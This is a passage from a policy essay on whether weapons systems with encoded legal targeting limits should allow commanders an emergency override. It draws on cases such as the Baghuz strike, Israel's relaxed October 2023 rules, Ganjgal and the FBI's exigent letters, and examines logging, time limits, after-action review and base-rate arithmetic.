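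The effect on civilians is harder to establish. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who helped write a 2018 report on civilian casualties, told the Times that the casualty rate in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated, and reached ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. Bryant cites a 2018 review, probably the same report, which found that letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". Both could be true, because the review was about who approved a strike, whereas the complaint about Talon Anvil was that it skipped the checks. The fighting in Syria also differed from that in Afghanistan, so the self-defence claims can't explain the whole difference in casualty rates.

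A strike in March 2017 illustrates what the checks might have prevented. Talon Anvil had intelligence that a building in the village of Karama was an ISIS command centre. The drones detected no movement and no enemy radios, and others on the team wanted to watch for a couple of hours. According to Philipps, Talon Anvil ordered a 500-pound bomb immediately, and the crew then saw women and children stumbling out of the smoke. They counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured.

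Some people argued to Philipps that the aggressive bombing saved lives overall. If a more careful campaign had taken eight years instead of four, ISIS would have had longer to brutalize the people in its territory. This is a serious argument for bombing quickly, but it does little to justify calling the strikes self-defence, because a government that wanted a faster campaign could have openly relaxed the ordinary rules.

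### The strike at Baghuz

By 18 March 2019, American and allied Syrian forces had surrounded the last ISIS fighters, along with thousands of their relatives, in a camp at Baghuz in eastern Syria. The fighters counterattacked before dawn that day. According to US Central Command's account, which Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reprints with critical notes, the American drones had run out of missiles after six hours of fighting. Syrian troops in danger of being overrun then asked for air support. The Syrians reported no civilians in the area, and the task force saw none on video from its remaining drone, which had only a standard-definition camera. An F-15 dropped three bombs, and the strike was logged as self-defence.

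Another drone, with a much better camera, was filming the same ground for the air operations centre in Qatar. The task force didn't know it was there, and worked in such secrecy that the staff in Qatar didn't know a strike was coming. The Times reported that this video showed two or three armed men who did not seem to be fighting, near a crowd of women and children sheltering by the river. An Air Force lawyer in Qatar reported a possible war crime, and also told the command of concerns that the unit was adding details to the strike log to justify the claim of self-defence.

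The official casualty figures have changed. In 2021 Central Command said the bombs had killed 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians and about 60 people it could not classify. After a later review, the Pentagon counted 52 enemy fighters and four civilians killed and 15 civilians wounded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*.

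General Michael Garrett led that review, with a committee of 20 who examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. The public summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), concludes that the commander who authorised the strike broke neither the law of war nor the ROE. The commander had repeatedly received confirmation that the area was clear, and Garrett judged him on what he knew at the time, the same standard the Nuremberg judges applied to Rendulic. Garrett found no evidence of a cover-up. But the military had missed its own reporting deadlines and never formally closed the case, so the deaths did not appear in its reports to Congress.

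Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022) criticised the Pentagon for publishing only a summary of the review, and said the review exposed continuing flaws in how the military accounts for civilian harm. The summary doesn't explain how some 60 people whose status was undetermined came to be counted mostly as fighters. Even if all of Garrett's findings were right, the self-defence procedure let a commander acting in good faith bomb a crowd that colleagues in Qatar could see on a screen.

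An earlier military investigation had recommended two changes, which Central Command says it has made. Similar strikes now need high-definition video, and the strike cell must coordinate with any allied surveillance aircraft nearby. According to the notes in Just Security, if these precautions were feasible afterwards, they were feasible before, and the law requires feasible precautions. This argument is most convincing for the second change, since a call to Qatar might have taken a minute, and an emergency procedure can keep checks that fast while dropping slower ones.

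Garrett offered the review's recommendations for the Pentagon's new plan to reduce civilian harm. The administration ended that programme in 2025, lowered the level of approval required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, according to interviews with current and former national security staff (Allam, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026). The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Hegseth to keep the programme, and by August 2026 the criticism seemed likely to bring part of it back (Rose and Allam, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*,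 2026).

### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership relaxed its targeting rules for a whole air campaign, whereas Talon Anvil had claimed its exception separately for each strike.

At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. That morning, Hamas and allied groups had invaded southern Israel, killed up to 1,200 people, taken about 250 hostages and fired thousands of rockets. A senior officer said the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. This account comes from *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers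 and officials.

The limits changed several times over the next four months.

| Date | What officers could approve |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes only if no civilians would be hurt; sometimes a risk to as many as five; rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | A risk to as many as 20 civilians per strike, even for low-ranking fighters |
| 8 October | The same, with a cap of 500 civilians endangered per day across all strikes |
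| 10 October | The same, with no daily cap |
| 5 November | Special permission needed to endanger more than ten in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed to endanger more than ten for nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders |

The full exception therefore lasted 29 days, and the partial exception lasted much longer. At the end of 2024, mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered up to ten civilians, which would have been rare before the war.

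The order had no expiry date, and its limits did not closely follow the emergency. By 9 October the military said it had regained control of the Israeli communities near the Gaza border. The next day the leadership removed the daily cap. The invasion that prompted the order was largely over by then, though rockets were still falling and a war with Lebanon was still possible.

Officers used the exception heavily. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months. The monitoring group Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had documented in any comparable period anywhere. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, counted more than 15,000 dead in the first two months. The order was only one cause. Israel was also attacking far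 more targets than in earlier wars, and Hamas hid fighters and weapons in homes and medical facilities.

Israeli protocols already contained four levels of risk, from zero civilians to 20, and the order made the highest the standard. The same could happen in any system with an adjustable limit, such as the "military necessity" number in Arkin's governor. When the people in charge are frightened, they may choose the top setting for everyone, and officers then have no reason to ask whether a particular target justifies it.

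Officers may also treat a numerical limit as a number they should reach. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read the daily cap of 500 as a quota. Israeli officials described the cap as a precaution.

A strike close to a hospital or school still required a senior commander's approval, but commanders regularly gave it. The order also made "roof knocks" optional. These small warning projectiles had given residents time to leave, but officers said their colleagues rarely used them after the order. In 2014 Israel gave two telephone warnings and a roof knock before attacking the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting. The bomb killed him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother.

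Israel's military, the IDF (2024), did not dispute in its published reply that the rules had changed. It said that its orders always require commanders to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that numerical limits are additional policy restrictions that do not replace the law. It added that the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its presence among civilians all affect which precautions are feasible and how much military advantage a strike offers.

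IHL sets no maximum number of civilian deaths, so raising a limit from five to 20 doesn't itself break the law, and killing a senior commander might justify a risk to 20 people. It is much harder to see how killing one of the lowest-ranking fighters at home could regularly justify the same risk. An officer who treated the limit of 20 as permission to strike, without weighing the particular target against the risk to civilians, would have obeyed the order but violated the proportionality rule.

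Even a strict limit does little good if the officer applying it misjudges how many people are in the building. Many officers relied on a rough model that compared mobile phone use in a neighbourhood with its pre-war level. When the military hit a house in Gaza City on 16 November, the model would have given an estimate of only a handful of people inside. Survivors said there were 52, and at least 42 died.

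### Areas of active hostilities

The United States has also relaxed its limits for whole regions. In 2013 President Obama set rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside conventional war zones. They called for high-level vetting and near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured, a far stricter standard than proportionality. But a president could declare a place an "area of active hostilities", where the military could instead use its ordinary wartime targeting rules. IHL applied both inside and outside these areas.

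President Trump's administration declared parts of three Yemeni provinces an "area of active hostilities" in January 2017, Daily Sabah (2017) reported. It did the same for parts of Somalia on 29 March. American forces in Somalia could already strike to defend their partners. They could now also attack al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, when it wasn't attacking anyone. Officials told VOA that the rules on avoiding civilian casualties would not be loosened.

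Strikes became more frequent. According to Airwars, 30 strikes hit Yemen within a month of the first press reports of the declaration, nearly as many as in all of 2016. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017 and 63 in 2019. These increases do not prove that more strikes were unlawful. The administration also wanted a more aggressive campaign, so it may have used the declarations to carry out an increase that would have happened anyway.

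Yet the commander in Africa, General Thomas Waldhauser, did not use all the freedom he had been given. According to Airwars (2017), he told journalists in April 2017 that he would keep the Obama-era criteria even though he no longer had to clear strikes with the White House. A less cautious successor might use the exception more widely.

Reports differ on whether the Somali declaration had a fixed end date. Good Morning America said it would last 180 days, which would have ended on 25 September 2017. But VOA and Critical Threats (2017), an American research project, reported "at least" 180 days, which is only a minimum. It is unclear whether the declaration ended after 180 days. Later that year the administration replaced Obama's rules with looser ones, so an expiry would no longer have restored the old limits.

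At least one declaration seems to have ended. In 2016 the Obama administration put the area around Sirte in Libya under the looser rules while US aircraft helped Libyan forces drive out ISIS. In January 2017 the Times reported that the administration had lifted the designation after the campaign. This is not quite certain, because Good Morning America still listed parts of Libya as an active area that March. If reporters who follow the Pentagon could not agree on where an exception applied, the public had little chance of noticing one that outlasted its purpose.

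### Fire support refused at Ganjgal

Soldiers can also die because a limit is enforced when it should be overridden. On 8 September 2009, about a dozen American advisers were walking towards the village of Ganjgal in eastern Afghanistan with Afghan soldiers and border police when insurgents opened fire from three sides. The advisers called repeatedly for artillery. It fired a few rounds early on, but staff at the nearest battalion's operations centre refused most of the requests, and helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds, along with several Afghan soldiers and an interpreter.

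Jonathan Landay, a reporter with the column, wrote that commanders had cited new rules on avoiding civilian casualties, although the advisers had told them the targets were not near the village. Captain William Swenson, who later received the Medal of Honor for his actions that day, complained to investigators that people in an air-conditioned operations centre had second-guessed him.

An Army colonel and a Marine colonel investigated and blamed the battalion's leadership, which they called negligent. Senior officers had been absent from the operations centre, and the staff on duty did not grasp how serious the fight was or pass the requests up the chain of command as they should have. Two officers received reprimands.

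The rules Landay mentioned came from a tactical directive that General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of NATO's forces in Afghanistan, had issued that July. It restricted air strikes and artillery fire on homes where civilians might be present, but allowed such attacks in self-defence when commanders had no other effective way to counter the threat. If Swenson was right about the targets, the directive permitted the artillery fire even without that exception.

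Ganjgal is therefore the closest of these cases to a mistaken refusal. Giving Swenson a permissive override might have saved lives, because he could see the hillside and the staff could not. The case is the best evidence here for trusting the person on the spot. Baghuz supports the opposite policy, because the people far away had the better view. A designer can't assume that the commander in the field will know more than headquarters, or the reverse.

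### How tighter rules worked in Afghanistan

McChrystal's directive also gives a rare chance to see what happens when a force tightens its rules during a war. He issued it after air strikes had killed many Afghan civilians, because he thought the deaths were turning people against the coalition and could make it lose the war.

Civilian deaths that the UN mission in Afghanistan attributed to Afghan government and international forces fell from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from air strikes alone fell from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010. In February 2010 McChrystal also told troops to practise "courageous restraint", particularly at vehicle checkpoints, and civilian casualties at checkpoints halved over the next eight months, according to CSIS's *Operational Security, Accountability, and Civilian Casualties*. These declines came even though the number of foreign troops was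 rising quickly and the fighting was getting worse. Insurgents killed more civilians each year over the same period.

Many soldiers believed that the rules were getting their comrades killed. US military deaths in Afghanistan rose from 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010. But the number of American troops also roughly tripled, they moved into more dangerous areas, and roadside bombs, which the directive did not affect, caused a large share of the deaths. The totals can't show whether the directive led to soldiers' deaths. It may have done so in some fights and prevented deaths elsewhere. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found that insurgents attacked more often in an Afghan district in the weeks after coalition forces killed civilians there.

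General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010 and reissued the directive that August. He kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but forbade subordinate commanders to add further restrictions without his approval. Lower-ranking officers had apparently been adding their own safety margins, so soldiers asking for help faced a stricter rule than McChrystal had written. Programmers could also add margins to an encoded limit. If the law requires care near a hospital, the policy adds a 500-metre buffer and a cautious contractor adds another 200 metres, a commander may need an override for a strike that no authority meant to forbid.

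### The people who refused

Some of these commanders had a shot blocked by other people, though never by a machine. In Syria, pilots refused to drop bombs for Talon Anvil because they thought the risk to civilians was unreasonable, and intelligence analysts in the United States argued with it over a secure telephone line. The pilots and analysts could delay a strike or keep their own aircraft out of it, but Talon Anvil remained in charge. There seems to be no public count of how many strikes these refusals prevented.

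A pilot who refuses can explain why, and may notice something the rules don't cover. An encoded limit can't do that, but it can't be worn down by argument or swayed by career concerns. Talon Anvil could use its self-defence exception just by describing a strike in a certain way. With an encoded limit, someone would have had to read a refusal and give a second command to override it. That might have made the unit more careful, or the second command might have become a habit, as it did for nurses at the drug cabinet.

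An encoded limit would probably have made much less difference in the case of the Israeli order. Software with a limit of five civilians would have blocked many of the strikes of October 2023 until the leadership raised the limit to 20. After that, it would not have blocked an officer planning to bomb a house with 15 civilians inside.

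## Would logs, time limits and later review restrain a commander in combat?

Task Force 9 logged its airstrikes in Syria, and the military had procedures for reviewing them, but the unit still claimed self-defence for most of the strikes it called in. Better records and quicker reviews could plausibly have restrained it, as a supporter of break-glass might argue, but mainly if its commanders expected consequences, and commanders in combat often have good reason to expect very few.

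### What a log must record

People who know that someone can trace a command to them, and ask why they gave it, should be more careful about giving it. For this to work, a stranger must be able to reconstruct the decision months later. In the case of the launcher in the hospital grounds, the record would need at least:

- the limit that blocked the shot, with the versions of the map, no-strike list and software in use
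- the picture the commander actually saw, since two cameras can show the same ground very differently, as they did at Baghuz
- whether anyone warned the hospital, how, and when the deadline ran out
- the alternatives the commander considered
- where the weapon hit and what the sensors showed afterwards

The system should also record the refusals that commanders accept. Without that record, a reviewer can't tell whether a unit overrides one refusal in a hundred or nine in ten.

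US strike records have often been much poorer than this. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022), a study that Congress required, found that staff sometimes typed strike logs by hand. Some people assessing civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria could not access the classified network that held the official strike assessments. After the military replaced the system that stored its strike video, one official had to fly to another country to fetch a hard copy of the database.

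The assessors had the most trouble finding video and damage assessments for strikes in self-defence, because these urgent strikes, unlike planned ones, did not come with a file of intelligence and estimates. An emergency override would resemble them, so its records would probably be sparse too unless the system made them automatically.

Automatic logging can fail when communications break down. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. An equipment failure had left the aircraft unable to send video or electronic messages. An enemy can also block transmissions by jamming, and may shoot down the drone that carries the best camera.

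Engineers can limit the loss by sending the smallest items first. A note of who overrode which limit takes a few hundred bytes, which a weak radio link may carry even when it can't carry video. The link can also carry a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. A common kind is 32 bytes long regardless of the file's size, and changing a single frame of a video would change the hash. If headquarters received the hash before the shot, a reviewer would notice if anyone later substituted an edited video.

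The hashes can protect the log as well. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry and *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint, each new hash *h*ₙ covers the previous hash joined to the new entry:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

If each log entry includes a hash of the one before it, altering or deleting an old entry changes every later hash, and headquarters can detect the change as long as it holds the latest hash. But a hash can't restore video that was destroyed with the drone, or show that the commander entered a false reason.

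Designers also have to decide what happens when even the short note doesn't get through. If the override stops working, an enemy can disable it by jamming. If it keeps working with no record, a commander who wants to avoid questions has a reason to cut the link. The least bad option is probably to allow the override, store the record at the command post, and treat any missing record as grounds for an investigation.

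### How a stated emergency became a stock phrase

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI wanted telephone records quickly. US law let phone companies hand them over voluntarily in certain emergencies. Otherwise the FBI needed legal process, such as a national security letter, which only a limited number of senior officials could sign. In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, Fine (2010) told Congress how the bureau bypassed both requirements.

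FBI agents in New York first used grand jury subpoenas, then began sending "exigent letters" instead, promising that subpoenas would follow. A unit at headquarters took up the practice and issued at least 722 of these letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. Most used the same wording, which cited "exigent circumstances" and said that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to prosecutors.

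Some of the letters concerned urgent investigations, including some of the most serious terrorist threats of those years. But employees sent many of them when there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena. When Fine's office asked employees why they had signed, some said they thought somebody else had reviewed the letters. Others said they had inherited the practice, or that the phone companies accepted the letters. Phone company staff worked in the unit's office and sometimes drafted the letters for agents to sign.

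All of those letters gave a reason, so software that only required a reason would have accepted them. Such software would be only slightly better than the Norwegian hospital systems that accepted a full stop as a reason.

In time the unit often skipped the letters too. Its staff asked for records by email, by phone or on post-it notes, and sometimes looked at a phone company employee's screen. One senior counterterrorism official said it was like "having the ATM in your living room". These informal requests covered at least 3,500 phone numbers, but the FBI's records were so poor that the inspectors could not determine the total.

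In 2006, after the inspectors had begun asking questions, the FBI began issuing blanket national security letters to cover its past requests. It issued 11, and none mentioned that the FBI already had the records, in some cases for more than three years. The law did not allow this kind of retroactive approval.

An override screen could make such a habit harder by asking for facts that a reviewer can check. A statement that a named officer warned the hospital by radio at 14:10 is much easier to disprove than a claim of "urgent military need", which a reviewer could almost never show to be false. Knowingly making a false official statement is also a crime in the US armed forces. The system could fill in most of the other facts, since a commander under rocket fire has no time for a long form.

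### When an override should end

A time limit ends the permission regardless of what the commander fears. It is meant to force a new decision when the situation may have changed. Designers can make an override expire at a set time or at the end of an engagement or mission.

| The override ends | For the launcher | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a set time | Ten minutes after the second officer approves it | It may run out just before a justified shot, or leave time for several more |
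| After one engagement | When the munition hits, or the system loses track of the launcher | A commander may treat a second launcher nearby as part of the same engagement |
| After the mission | When the campaign against the rocket crews is over | The campaign may last for years |

Ending the override when the engagement ends best fits the reason for it, which concerns one target. A time limit is a good backup, particularly if the timer is on the weapon itself and keeps running when communications fail. Tying the override to the mission barely limits it, because missions can last for years. The American-led operation against ISIS began in 2014, and US forces were still operating under its name in 2025.

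None of these limits would prevent the first shot. If the commander wrongly overrides the block on the full ward, the missile may hit it one minute into the ten-minute override. Time limits can prevent only later shots, and only if the override is difficult to renew.

A time limit that is easy to renew can let an emergency continue for decades, as has happened in the United States. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than 45 years. They have long given the same explanation, that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the 1981 agreements are still being carried out.

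The act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Neither house voted on ending one until 2019, when both voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution. In 2023, Congress ended the Covid emergency with a resolution that President Biden signed.

Not all these renewals are abuse, since many of the emergencies are now mainly a legal basis for economic sanctions, which governments often want to keep for decades. But the yearly expiry has not kept emergencies short, because the person who holds the power also renews it.

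Emergency surveillance works differently. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it taps the phone of a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general may authorise the tap at once, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally may not use what it learned unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

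This has not made emergency surveillance rare in every period. Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators in 2003 that he had issued more than 170 emergency authorisations, over three times the total for the 23 years before the September 2001 attacks. An increase is unsurprising after such an attack, and the government still had to justify each authorisation to a judge within days. Congress has also extended the deadline twice, from 24 hours to 72 in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

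The judge also depends on what the government says. Fine checked 37 surveillance court applications related to phone numbers from the exigent letters and informal requests, and found four sworn declarations in which FBI staff had misstated how the bureau got its information. The Justice Department considered the errors immaterial but reported them to the court.

A force could copy the main feature of FISA by suspending a commander's power to override after one use, until somebody outside the chain of command confirmed that the use was justified. If overrides were as rare as they should be, the suspension would do little harm. If a unit needed three overrides in an afternoon because its map was wrong, the suspension might leave the town exposed, and correcting the map would be a better remedy.

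A court can stop the government from using a conversation it should not have heard, which removes much of the reason to break the rules. A military override could not include this remedy, because no reviewer can take the benefit of a strike away from the commander who ordered it.

### What reviewers of air strikes miss

After-action review should deter misuse and help a force learn from its mistakes. It can do neither unless the reviewers find out what the weapon did to the people near the target.

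Logs, time limits and later review frequently fail to restrain a commander in combat. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which ground investigators found civilian casualties in 21 cases where the military had also assessed the damage from aerial video. The video assessments had missed the casualties in 19 of those cases. Aerial video doesn't show bodies under a collapsed roof.

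Assessors also tended to treat a lack of images as evidence that nobody had died. Officially, they should accept a report of civilian casualties if it is more likely than not to be true. In March 2017 US forces attacked a school near Raqqa in Syria, believing that 30 ISIS fighters were using it. The military rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no pictures of any. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including relatives of the dead, and learned that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. The military changed its finding when it received this evidence.

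For 2019, the US military counted 21 civilian deaths from its operations in Syria, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118. Errors by outside groups seem unlikely to explain a gap that large, though these groups lack the military's strike records and may attribute another country's bomb to the United States.

*In Search of Answers*, a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, examined 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015. Investigators inspected the site in only 16 per cent of cases (The Intercept, 2020). They interviewed American military witnesses but almost entirely ignored survivors and relatives (The Nation, 2024).

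Reviewers sometimes cannot visit the site of a strike or interview witnesses. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* cites contested ground as the reason neither was done after three strikes in Yemen in 2025. Those strikes account for all the civilian deaths in its total for the year. The report also contains a mistake about the strike near Saada, listing 68 dead and 47 injured in a table but 47 dead and 68 injured in the text below it. Human Rights Watch (2026) uses the higher number of deaths and wants investigators to treat two of the strikes as possible war crimes.

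With a logged override, reviewers would know exactly which strikes to examine and could start before anyone reported a death. But they would still have to find out who was in the building. In the case of the full ward, the roof that collapsed and killed the patients would hide their bodies from the camera.

When investigators do establish what happened, serious punishment seldom follows. The military disciplined 16 people for the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, with measures such as reprimands, but prosecuted nobody. It punished nobody for an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including seven children. Some of these outcomes may have been right, since an honest mistake is not a crime, but a commander who hears about them will still conclude that the risk of serious punishment is small.

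Forces also learn less from investigations than they could. McNerney and colleagues heard that even the people involved in an incident often never saw the results.

### The Pentagon's civilian harm offices since 2025

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions that addressed many of these faults. The actions included better assessments and a shared database of civilian harm. ProPublica reports that about 200 staff were assigned to this work, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

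The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, though slow hiring and weak oversight had caused delays. The database was due to start operating that October.

But in February 2025 senior officials proposed to shrink or abolish the Center, and the Army proposed to scrap the plan and the policy behind it. In March staff learned that their offices would close, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. The Army stopped paying for the database. The committee in charge of the plan had not met since December 2024. By the end of September 2025 the Center had shrunk from about 40 people to nine, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

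All this happened without a formal decision. Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced one as of April 2026, and federal law still required both the Center and a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with that law. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way and did not agree that the plan was necessary.

Hegseth saw the civilian protection programme as a distraction from "maximum lethality". Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that he offered his top commanders three levels of cuts in early 2025. Nine chose the mildest, and two refused all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong targets.

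The effects showed in the 2026 war with Iran. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. He knew of one active investigation, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents of reported civilian harm in Iran. Officials also said that the Center could not investigate a US attack on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

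Software may make up for some of the lost staff. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant that the Center developed cut the time needed to check information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. That should help planners find out where civilians are before a strike, but people still have to open investigations and interview survivors.

Even if the department restores part of the programme, a force that promised to review every override would have to consider how quickly these cuts happened. The people who were supposed to carry out the policy left while it was still in force.

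### When the commander's superiors wanted the override

The force that caused the harm normally carries out the first investigation, as the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Series* notes. This is practical because the force has the video, the logs and the people who were there. It works reasonably well if a junior officer has overridden a limit against the wishes of headquarters.

Later review works badly if headquarters wanted the strike. A colonel who told a battalion to do whatever it took to stop the rockets is unlikely to look for fault in the officer who did so. Command responsibility can make this worse, because a finding that the strike was unlawful may lead to questions about what the colonel knew. And if a government has relaxed its rules, as Israel's did in October 2023, the officer who used the relaxed limit was following policy.

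Lawyers inside the organisation may not be enough of a check. FBI lawyers learned about the exigent letters in late 2004 and failed to stop them. About three years after the headquarters unit began using the letters, the bureau's general counsel's office told the unit to reword them but approved their continued use. After Baghuz, an Air Force lawyer raised the alarm, but the war crimes investigation that the warning should have triggered never took place, according to Ramming Chappell (2024).

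The FBI ended the exigent letters only when the inspector general published a first report in March 2007. It then trained its staff, moved the phone company employees out of its offices and purged the records for nearly 20 per cent of the phone numbers involved. The inspector general worked for the Justice Department but not for the FBI, and could publish what he found. This case is the best evidence that review can end the misuse of an emergency power, although ending it took four years from the unit's first letter.

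An outside reviewer also needs protection from the government. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other departments. The office still produced its critical report in 2026, but can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. In the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused Hegseth of pushing out senior military lawyers who advise commanders on the law of war.

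A partial remedy is to send each override record to an outside body, such as a legislative committee's staff, as soon as the system creates it. Superiors could then delay the review but not hide the override. The records would be secret, and some would help an enemy who obtained them, so the body would need cleared staff and secure systems. It would also need the will to act, which Congress has seldom shown over national emergencies.

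### How much a later penalty can deter

A review after a strike on the full ward can't help the patients. It can only influence what this commander and others do next, depending on how likely they think a penalty is and how soon they expect it. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

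A rough calculation shows how small that certainty could be. Suppose a commander makes an unjustified override and kills civilians. Reviewers discover the deaths as often as the aerial video did in the Afghan cases, 2 times in 21. They then correctly judge half of those overrides unjustified, and half of those judgments lead to a penalty. The commander's chance of being penalised is

2/21 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/42,

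or about 2.4 per cent. The two halves are guesses, and probably generous ones. If investigators visited the site or reached witnesses by phone, and so discovered the deaths two times in three, the chance would rise to one in six without any change in the punishment.

Slow review is just as much of a problem. A hospital employee who opens the wrong record may get an email the same night, but it was 2025 before US Africa Command acknowledged that an airstrike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 had killed a teenage boy, in addition to the woman and child whose deaths it had already admitted. The Department of War also added eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018. Assessors were right to go back to these cases, and in Iraq they had site visits and witness interviews to work from. But after seven years most of the people involved will have changed posts or left the service.

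Survivors can receive an acknowledgement and some money, but this too is uncommon. The department decided against making payments over any of the three Yemen strikes, and The Nation reports that the Pentagon made no payments in 2020 and one in 2021.

Review probably has the most effect on people who use an override casually and expect to use it again, as the FBI's agents did. The commander who believes that forty people in the town are about to die will not give much weight to a one-in-six chance of a reprimand next year, and might think even a certain reprimand worth accepting.

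## How hard should an override be to invoke, and would none be better?

If later penalties restrain commanders so weakly, it matters more how hard the override is to use. How hard it should be depends on how often the system refuses by mistake and how well commanders can tell which refusals are mistaken.

### How many overrides would be justified

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system blocks 10,000 strikes, 100 of which the law permits. Commanders override the block on 95 of those 100. They also override it on 10 per cent of the 9,900 strikes that the law forbids, which allows 990 unlawful strikes. Only 95 of the 1,085 overrides, or about 9 per cent, are justified.

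These commanders accept nine out of ten correct refusals, so they are not especially reckless. But correct refusals outnumber mistaken ones by 99 to 1, so a modest error rate produces many bad overrides. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, where most positive results are false alarms.

The share changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Mistaken refusals, out of 10,000 | Correct refusals that commanders override | Justified overrides | Unjustified overrides | Share justified |
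| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 2,850 | 700 | 80% |

If *p* is the proportion of refusals that are mistaken, *s* the proportion of those that commanders override, and *f* the proportion of correct refusals that they override, the justified share is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the system mistakenly refuses 3,000 lawful strikes, the override looks indispensable. Commanders are right four times out of five when they use it, and would reasonably protest if anyone took it away. But that share is high mainly because the legal limits are badly encoded. Suppose engineers fix 2,900 of the mistakes, so that those strikes go ahead without an override. The same commanders would then make 95 justified overrides instead of 2,850, and the same 700 unjustified ones, so the justified share would fall from 80 to 12 per cent.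 The override would have become less useful because fewer lawful strikes depended on it, but an auditor who watched only the percentage might wrongly conclude that the commanders had become worse.

Better encoding may also reduce commanders' errors. Officers who know that three refusals in ten are wrong will probably stop reading the explanations, much as hospital staff did when their ordinary permissions didn't fit their work. If only one refusal in a hundred is wrong, officers have more reason to read the explanations. But they may also trust the refusals too much and let a wrong one stand.

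The kind of difficulty matters as well as the amount. If a long form discourages half of all overrides, justified and unjustified alike, the justified share in the first case stays at 9 per cent. Requiring a second sensor reading works better, because a commander can often get one when right about the quarry but usually can't when wrong. If this requirement stopped nine in ten unjustified overrides and one in ten justified ones, about 99 unjustified and 86 justified overrides would remain, and the justified share would rise to 46 per cent.

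### A central bank that the government can overrule
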